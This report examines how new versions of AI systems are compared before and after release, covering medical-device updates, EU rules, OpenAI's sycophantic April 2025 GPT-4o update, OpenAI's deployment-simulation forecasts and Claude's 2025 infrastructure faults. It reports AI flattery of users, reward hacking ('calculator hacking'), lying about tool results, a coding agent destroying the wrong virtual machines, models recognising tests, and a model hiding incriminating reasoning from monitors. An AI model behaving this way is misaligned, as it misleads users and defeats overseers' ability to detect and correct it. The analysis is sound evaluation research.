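The plan set a non-inferiority margin of ten points and fixed minimums of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity. Version 2 passed. Its gain in sensitivity came from three more correctly identified patients and could easily be chance, but the data rule out a loss of ten points.

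A ten-point non-inferiority margin is wide for a test that detects only 41% of cases. If each later update had to be non-inferior only to the one before, two updates could lower sensitivity to 21%. The 30% floor would prevent that in this case. A much narrower margin would have been impractical with 83 patients, since the confidence interval includes a loss of 1.2 points even though version 2 did better.

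The 300 patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the comparison does not show how either version performs on current scans. If IMVARIA tests many future updates on the same patients, it may also choose versions that happen to suit them. Feng and colleagues avoid this in their policies by testing each version only on data collected after it has been proposed. IMVARIA has kept version 1 in use for patients whose lung capacity is unknown, so it could run both versions on new patients.

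### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. A provider must have such a system assessed before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which explains the rule, adds that the assessment must have covered these changes.

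The first assessment is therefore the reference. CERRE points out that providers can strategically describe future changes more broadly at the start to need fewer new assessments later. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. If assessors accept a vague one, such as "periodic retraining on new data", a long series of small losses could fall within it. In June 2026, the European Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

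These duties do not yet apply. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, says medical devices will have to meet the Act's requirements as well as those of the Medical Devices Regulation, which already applies. Afdideh and colleagues write that no EU instrument yet provides an equivalent of the FDA's change control plans.

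Both sets of rules on updates cover changes that a manufacturer makes. They do not apply when a model stays the same but its performance declines because patients or equipment have changed. Afdideh and colleagues note that the US FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture such a gradual decline either, because the decline does not count as a reportable event.

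## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and comparison with the previous version

OpenAI relied on its own comparisons between the new version and the one in use when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025, and it needed no regulator's approval. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Software companies have several ways to compare versions. In a champion–challenger comparison, both versions process the same inputs, and the company scores the results. In a canary release, a small share of real users gets the new version first, and the company extends the release if nothing goes wrong. An A/B test assigns real users to the old or new version at random, so any difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version. The company still has to choose which differences to measure.

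### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, since its launch in May 2024. For each update, engineers tested many small changes to the training process separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

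The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Complaints started immediately, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more serious reports, including one of ChatGPT praising a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

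By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

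### What the checks measured

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of many candidates |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
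| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some found it slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the release process | None |

The accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this candidate.

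OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. In a 2025 blog post about OpenAI's explanation, the programmer Simon Willison says the biggest mistake was putting evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the testers' concerns, though this is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot tell how strong a warning this was. But only the testers were checking for something the other tests did not measure, so good results on those tests did not address their concern.

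### How a better-liked model can be a worse one

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and said only that each change may have contributed.

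Changes that look harmless separately can together make training favor flattery. As a made-up example, suppose the original reward is 0.30 higher for a frank answer than for a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that difference by 0.12. With any one change, the frank answer still scores 0.18 higher, so training continues to favor it. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.06 higher, so training favors flattery.

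That does not explain why OpenAI missed the problem, because the company also tested the combined model. The larger problem was that its A/B test measured approval, which flattery can raise. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 70% of frank replies and 80% of flattering ones. If the share of flattering replies rises from 10% to 40%, overall approval rises from 71% to 74%. A larger test would only make OpenAI more certain of the improvement. Grading 32 replies from each version for flattery would give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

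OpenAI used the ratings both as a reward in training and as a measure in the A/B test, so the test was not an independent check on the new reward signal. A model that had learned to collect thumbs-up ratings at the expense of honesty would likely do well on the test.

### Equal pass rates and different behavior

A model's average score can stay the same while its behavior changes on many individual prompts. Suppose two versions each pass 95% of 1,000 test prompts, so each fails 50. Their pass/fail results could be identical on every prompt, or differ on as many as 100 prompts (10%) if they have no failures in common. In the second case, the new version could have fixed 50 formatting errors but started giving bad advice in 50 conversations about suicide.

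The disagreement rate measures this directly. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define it for consecutive versions as

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)),

where g is the outcome for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. Some disagreements are improvements, so a team has to read them. *Positive-Congruent Training*, a 2020 paper on image classifiers, uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In the example, the negative flip rate is 5%.

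Even a disagreement rate depends on what the grader labels. Abbas and colleagues note that it misses changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. A correct solution to a math problem passes with or without a paragraph of unearned praise, so comparing GPT-4o's versions on correctness alone would have missed the flattery.

Averages across topics can also hide problems in individual topics. Willison quotes a 2026 analysis in which Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. If spirituality made up 2% of the conversations and its sycophancy rate doubled, the overall rate would still be below 10%.

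### Paired analysis

Once two versions have answered the same prompts, a team can count the disagreements in each direction. Here is a possible result for 1,000 prompts:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 925 | 25 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 40 |

The pass rate has fallen from 95% to 93.5%. If the team treats the two rates as coming from separate sets of prompts, the one-sided p-value is 7.5%, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. But 965 of the prompts tell the team nothing about which version is better, because both versions passed or both failed. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the other 35. With b losses and c gains, its statistic is

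(b − c)² / (b + c),

which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom if the versions are equally good. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact one-sided version. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 25 losses in 35 tosses is 0.8%, so the decline is significant after all.

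If the versions are equally good, the variance of the difference in pass rates is D/N for a paired comparison on N prompts with disagreement rate D, and 2p(1 − p)/N for separate sets of N prompts with pass rate p. With a pass rate of 50% and a disagreement rate of 10%, which Kübler and colleagues consider typical of compressed models, the paired comparison needs a fifth as many prompts per version.

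They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using 25,282 benchmark questions:

| Change to the model | Questions whose score changed | Change in accuracy | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 63% |
| Weights and calculations in 8-bit numbers | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 60% |
| 8-bit numbers only in the attention mechanism and its stored data | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.002% |

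The two 8-bit versions have almost the same disagreement rate, but only one is worse. It had about 1,240 losses and 1,040 gains, while the other had about 1,100 of each. An alarm based only on the disagreement rate would not have distinguished them.

The second run shows that some disagreement occurs even when the model has not changed. The researchers had turned off random sampling, but small rounding differences still changed some answers. When they turned sampling on at a low setting for a set of difficult questions, about 20% of scores changed each time. A team therefore has to run the old version twice to learn how much disagreement is normal.

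McNemar's test detects a net loss, but not an exchange of minor faults for serious ones. In the example where each version fails a different 50 prompts, b and c are equal and the statistic is zero, even if the new version's failures are more serious. A team that cares about safety should therefore also test the dangerous categories separately and read the negative flips.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions whose score rarely changes. On one benchmark, removing questions whose score never changed in ten runs cut the test almost in half and kept 89% of the disagreements caused by the 8-bit attention mechanism. Dropping such questions is sensible for measuring average accuracy but risky for safety, because a new fault may first appear on a prompt that the old version always handled well.

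### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its evaluations and publicly explain even subtle updates. It said it planned to let volunteers try some models early.

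OpenAI has kept at least part of this commitment. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the new default model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Soon afterward, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer". Its announcement, quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous version.

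OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so a good score in these results may partly reflect what the grader can recognize. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the concern that such training will eventually produce subtler flattery instead of less flattery. The A/B figures are stronger evidence because they come from real conversations, but they have the same weakness if OpenAI used the same grader.

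The comparison with the latest GPT-4o is also generous. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version OpenAI restored in April dated from late March and was one of the versions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "too sycophant-y". OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. This may be a case of baseline creep, which OpenAI could have checked by running the original GPT-4o of May 2024 on the same prompts.

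OpenAI now publishes comparisons between small updates. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the default model of August 15, 2025, with its October 3 replacement and introduces tests for emotional reliance. The company has also begun replaying past conversations through new models before release. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, compares two new models with predecessors spanning at least five months, but it includes no evaluation labeled sycophancy, so outsiders cannot tell from the card whether OpenAI still runs one.

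That update also tested OpenAI's promise about blocking launches. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the June version to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models. OpenAI released it anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies. This is a better reason than in 2025, since the experiments measured the harmful behavior and not just approval. But such replies are rare in ordinary use, and OpenAI did not report the smallest increase the experiments could detect. The choice of reference also matters, because GPT-5.6 Sol still scored higher than the first version of the previous model, which had scored only 83.9%.

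### Whether the safeguards worked

The system arguably worked. OpenAI noticed the problem within three days, had a working older version to return to, and published an unusually detailed account, which Willison compares to a good report on a service outage. No set of tests will cover everything that hundreds of millions of people ask, so some faults will appear only in use. A company that can reverse an update quickly can also risk releasing improvements sooner.

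This is a good reason to keep old versions ready, but it does little to justify this release. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. Georgetown Law concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely. The company already knew about the fault and could easily have tested for it, so users should not have had to discover it.

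A slower canary release would have exposed fewer people but might not have changed the decision. OpenAI had already tested the model on a small group, and the result was favorable because the company measured what those users liked. OpenAI later rolled the model back because its flattery was so crude that people complained. The March version caused no comparable outcry and remained the default for months, although company leaders had begun receiving puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

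## OpenAI's replay of past conversations through a new model

A company can test a new chatbot by shadow deployment, as researchers did with the mammogram system in London. AWS's *Shadow tests* describes a version in which the software sends the new model a copy of each live request but returns only the current model's response. The team can log the new model's responses and compare them with the current model's later.

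Replay works well for mammograms because each one is a complete case. In a conversation, what the user writes next depends on the last reply. Suppose a user writes that the neighbors are spying on them. The current model suggests other explanations, and the user drops the subject. The candidate model would have agreed, and the user might then have asked how to get back at the neighbors. The log contains the candidate's bad reply but not what the user would have written next, because the user never saw that reply.

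In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe a similar method, called deployment simulation, that uses stored conversations. It also leaves out the later messages, but a team can run it as often as it likes before release and test several candidate models on the same conversations.

### How the simulation works

Call the model in use Y and the candidate X. The method has five steps:

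1. The team draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to that message, which is called the prefix, and deletes the rest.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that the team was not already tracking.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes a grader for each, in the form of written instructions to a language model. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
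5. After release, the team runs the same graders on X's real conversations and compares the results with the forecasts.

Let r(X→Y) be the rate at which X misbehaves when it answers prefixes from Y's conversations, and let r(X) be X's rate in real use. The method uses r(X→Y) to forecast r(X).

Keeping the graders fixed lets the team check the forecast, but a forecast can match the outcome even if the grader is often wrong. Suppose a behavior doubles from 5 to 10 cases per 100,000 replies, and the grader catches every case but also flags 50 harmless replies per 100,000. The measured rate then rises only from 55 to 60. The simulation could forecast this rise perfectly while the team missed the doubling.

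### The test on four models

Williams and colleagues studied the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 were with each of the others. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those.

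The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence. Most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strictest test, because the researchers worked out the others after the fact. They registered a set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the final forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes, though too late to influence the release.

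### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's older method uses "challenging prompts", which come from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 changes in real rates over three updates. Of the 13 changes that were at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction of 12, and the challenging prompts predicted the direction of 7.

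Part of the gap comes from the extremism category. None of the four models gave an unsafe reply to the challenging prompts on extremism, so those prompts predicted no change three times, and the researchers counted each prediction as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts were right 7 times. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts were right 9 times, both little better than chance.

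But nobody knows before release which changes will turn out to be large, so for a release decision it is more useful to know how often a large *forecast* change has the right direction. In the published rates for these nine categories, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold 12 times and got the direction right 10 times. In one of those ten, it forecast that the rate of harmful replies about self-harm would fall more than fivefold, but the actual rate fell by only about a tenth.

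OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7. But most rates did not change much between versions. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 also gives a median error of about 1.5-fold.

The researchers had registered the hypothesis that their method would beat this assumption of no change. They scored each forecast p by

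−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where K is the number of replies that the grader flagged out of N. The score is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the result does not support the hypothesis. These are some of the rates, per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
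|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best on lying about tools, where it correctly forecast that the rate would triple. Its error on fabricated facts roughly cancelled this gain, because the score gives more weight to common behaviors. Without the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have had the better average.

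The researchers first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made their method look better than it was. They found the mistake after seeing the outcomes and, to their credit, published the less favorable result. They also corrected an error that had weakened the challenging-prompts estimates. After that, the simulation had the better score in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 4.7%. They do not treat this as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

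### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It predicted a rate 85% below GPT-5.2's actual rate, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

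The audit for new kinds of misbehavior did better. It detected calculator hacking when the researchers ran it on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so OpenAI could have learned of the behavior before releasing that model. This is only weak evidence that the audit works in general, because the behavior was fairly common and the researchers already knew about it.

An audit of the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. The researchers infer that no new kind occurs in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 examples on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is about 0.5%. The inference assumes that the audit detects every kind of misbehavior that appears at least ten times, and one retrospective success is not enough to establish that.

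### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation is unrealistic or because conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. If X is GPT-5.4 and Y is GPT-5.2, then

r(X→Y) / r(X) = [r(X→Y) / r(X→X)] × [r(X→X) / r(X)].

The bracket containing r(X→Y) gives the prefix error because it compares the same model in the same simulation on old and new prefixes. The other bracket gives the environment error because it compares simulated replies to the new conversations with real ones.

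Suppose the real rate is 40, replaying the model's own conversations gives 10, and replaying older conversations gives 12. The environment makes the forecast four times too low and the prefixes make it 1.2 times too high, so the forecast is 3.3 times too low overall. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so one accurate forecast does not prove the simulation is realistic.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they say they have since fixed this.

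The small prefix error also helps answer the objection about missing later messages. GPT-5.4's own conversations contain its earlier replies and users' reactions to them, while the older prefixes contain GPT-5.2's replies and the reactions to those. If these differences mattered greatly, the two sets of prefixes would have given very different rates. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. However, a candidate that differs more from its predecessor, or has new tools, could change conversations more.

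A team can measure r(X→X) only after release, but it can check the environment earlier by replaying the current model's conversations through that same model. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 for its GPT-5.6 Sol system card. The median error was 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior.

OpenAI also began comparing one simulation with another, r(X→Y) with r(Y→Y), instead of with real rates. If the simulation halves both rates, their ratio is still correct. On this basis the company forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and judged it acceptable. The comparison fails when the simulation affects the two models differently, for instance when only one often uses a tool that the simulation reproduces badly. The GPT-5.6 Sol simulation showed no calculator hacking, which is modest reassurance after the earlier 21-fold error.

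OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. Re-baselining the measuring method had the same effect as re-baselining a model, because it left nothing comparable to the old figures. Running the old method on the new conversations would have preserved the comparison.

### Which conversations to use as the reference

Rates of misbehavior also changed while a single model was in use. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation within one deployment was larger than the median change between successive deployments. Switching models made more difference only among the largest changes, those above the 75th percentile.

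Some of this variation arose because OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during the deployments. Chance may also have contributed. The GPT-5.1 sample has about 50,000 conversations a week, so a behavior with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about five times a week. Chance alone could easily produce weekly counts from two to nine.

This makes it risky to judge a new model by comparing real rates before and after its release. Suppose a behavior rises steadily from 40 to 80 cases per 100,000 while the old model is in use, and the new model starts at 70. The new model looks worse than the old model's average of 60 but better than the old model did in its last weeks. Replaying the same prefixes through both models avoids the problem.

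The researchers sampled prefixes from conversations over a long period, since a long period may cover more kinds of use and be less affected by the season. They later concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. But a short period contains fewer conversations, and exam season or a major news story could dominate it. OpenAI could use recent prefixes to forecast rates and, if its privacy rules allow, also keep a fixed older set to check successive versions for baseline creep.

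The choice of reference matters just as much in OpenAI's tests of long conversations, where another model plays a difficult user and responds to each reply. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.5 system card that 98.1% of the model's replies in the emotional reliance test were acceptable. In the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.5 scores 91.5% on the test of the same name and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 95.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore 3.8 points above GPT-5.5's score in the newer card, but 2.8 points below GPT-5.5's score at release.

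OpenAI explains that its comparison scores come from the latest versions of earlier models, so they may differ slightly from the scores at launch. The three models before GPT-5.5 have identical scores in both cards, which suggests that GPT-5.5 changed rather than the test, unless OpenAI copied the older scores. Printing both scores for GPT-5.5 would have shown the decline.

### Whether models recognize a replay as a test

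A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI says this awareness has already affected some alignment evaluation results. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found so much of this awareness in the later model GPT-6 Astra that it considered low rates of misbehavior weak evidence about the model's alignment.

Replayed conversations should be harder to recognize because real users wrote the prompts. Williams and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts of its own work came from real use or from a test. They also searched its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being tested and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others grade or oversee it:

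| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
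| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

The judge seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests involved homework or users trying out the model.

Replay is much closer to real use than the other tests, but it is not identical. The model mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning for about 54 of 299,000 real replies and about 21 of 300,000 replayed ones. That gap is too large to be due to chance, which is further evidence that the simulated environment differed from the real one. Reading the reasoning also misses any awareness that the model does not write down.

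### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent can run programs, edit files and send requests over the internet, often hundreds of times in one task. Replaying such a task with real tools could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, such as the candidate model deleting a real database.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to a coding agent. The simulator had access to the tool responses from the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. The original responses are least useful when the candidate takes a very different approach from the old model.

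To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports 42% with that model as the judge. These figures describe typical tasks, so the simulator could still be unrealistic in rare situations, such as when an agent finds a password it should not use.

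In the GPT-5.5 simulation, OpenAI found that 0.01% of continuations contained serious misbehavior, meaning actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The rate was the same for GPT-5.4. The grader recognized known kinds of serious misbehavior well, but was worse at new ones. When OpenAI removed a category's description from the grader's instructions, the grader still rated 95% of the serious cases as at least moderately severe, but rated fewer than half as serious. People mainly review cases rated serious.

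The simulation showed more serious misbehavior for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored employees' use of the model. In one case, a user authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others. This agreement between simulation and real use is encouraging, but the simulation was not a blind forecast, because some prefixes came from an almost finished version of the model that employees were already using.

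OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the grader relies on the chain of thought, as OpenAI's earlier graders did, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its misbehavior is harder to detect.

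OpenAI points out that other tests also found Astra better at respecting security limits, and that it evaded monitors mostly when testers told it to. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that a model which misbehaves less often but hides it better is the combination to fear. OpenAI could reduce the doubt by grading both models' actions without their reasoning and checking whether the gap remains.

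### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three GPT-5-series models. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

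*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that WildChat prompts produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real-world rate, even though the old conversations contained nothing of the kind. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most relevant to agents as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled chats contained at most two user messages, so they rarely resemble long tasks with tools.

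Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought either. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, withholding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because an answer can sound confident even when the model expressed doubt in its reasoning.

Unlike private conversations, a public collection such as WildChat can give every laboratory the same fixed reference. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag anything in the responses that it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

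This could mean that ordinary chats reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious explanation, that common faults such as poor handling of uncertainty drive both rankings. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favor OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too, so a grader from another company would have been a better check.

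## Claude's quality declines of 2025 and 2026

In OpenAI's simulations, the largest forecast errors came from the software that ran the model. Such software can also change a model's behavior in real use, and it twice lowered the quality of Anthropic's model Claude. Neither decline came from a change in the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Both times, users noticed a problem before the company's tests detected one.

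### Three infrastructure faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and offers it through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's.

| Fault | Models affected | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
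| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, when Anthropic began to deploy a fix | Worse replies |
| Wrong configuration on TPU servers | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 (Opus) or September 2 (Sonnet) | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, errors in code |
| Compiler fault on TPUs | Haiku 3.5, probably also some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to September 4 (Haiku) or September 12 (Opus 3) | The most probable next word could drop out |

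The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's service, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%.

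The routing was also "sticky", so once a wrong server had answered a user, it would probably answer follow-up messages too. Some users therefore had long runs of bad replies while others had none, which made their reports hard to reconcile.

The compiler fault was harder to find. To write each token (a word or part of a word), Claude computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks at random among the most probable ones. On TPUs, Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and it sometimes gave completely wrong results. If the right token, with a probability of 90%, was left out, the software had to choose among tokens that shared the other 10%. A workaround from December 2024 hid the fault until engineers removed the workaround on August 26, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The errors depended on how many requests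 a chip processed together and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then released them to a small canary group. The evaluations did not capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In a programming task, for instance, it may write a faulty line, see the error message and correct it, so the task still counts as a success. Counting such corrections would be a more sensitive test than counting successes.

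Early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic began to investigate only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the jump with that day's traffic change.

### How an average hides a fault

If a fault affects a share q of requests and lowers their success rate by d, the average falls by q × d. Anthropic has not published d for the routing fault. Suppose it was 50 points, that Claude normally succeeds on 80% of test questions, and that the test questions go through the same routing as users' requests:

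| | 0.8% of requests affected | 16% of requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in average success | 0.4 points | 8 points |
| Chance that a 1,000-question test detects it | 9% | Nearly 100% |
| Questions needed for an 80% chance | About 62,000 | About 170 |

A 1,000-question test has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 points, which is three times the fall in the first column. The 9% chance of detecting that fall is barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. A paired comparison on the same questions helps only a little, because the standard error is still 1 point if two runs normally disagree on 10% of questions.

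Dividing the requests into slices makes the fault much easier to detect. On the wrong servers alone, success would be 30% instead of 80%, and seven questions would be enough to show the fall. But a team does not know where the fault is. With ten server types, five versions of the client (the program on the user's computer) and four kinds of session, there are 200 slices. After a Bonferroni correction for that many tests, 16 questions per slice would still be enough, or 3,200 in all instead of 62,000. Spreading the original 1,000 questions over the slices would not work, because each slice would get only five, and even five wrong answers would not meet the corrected threshold.

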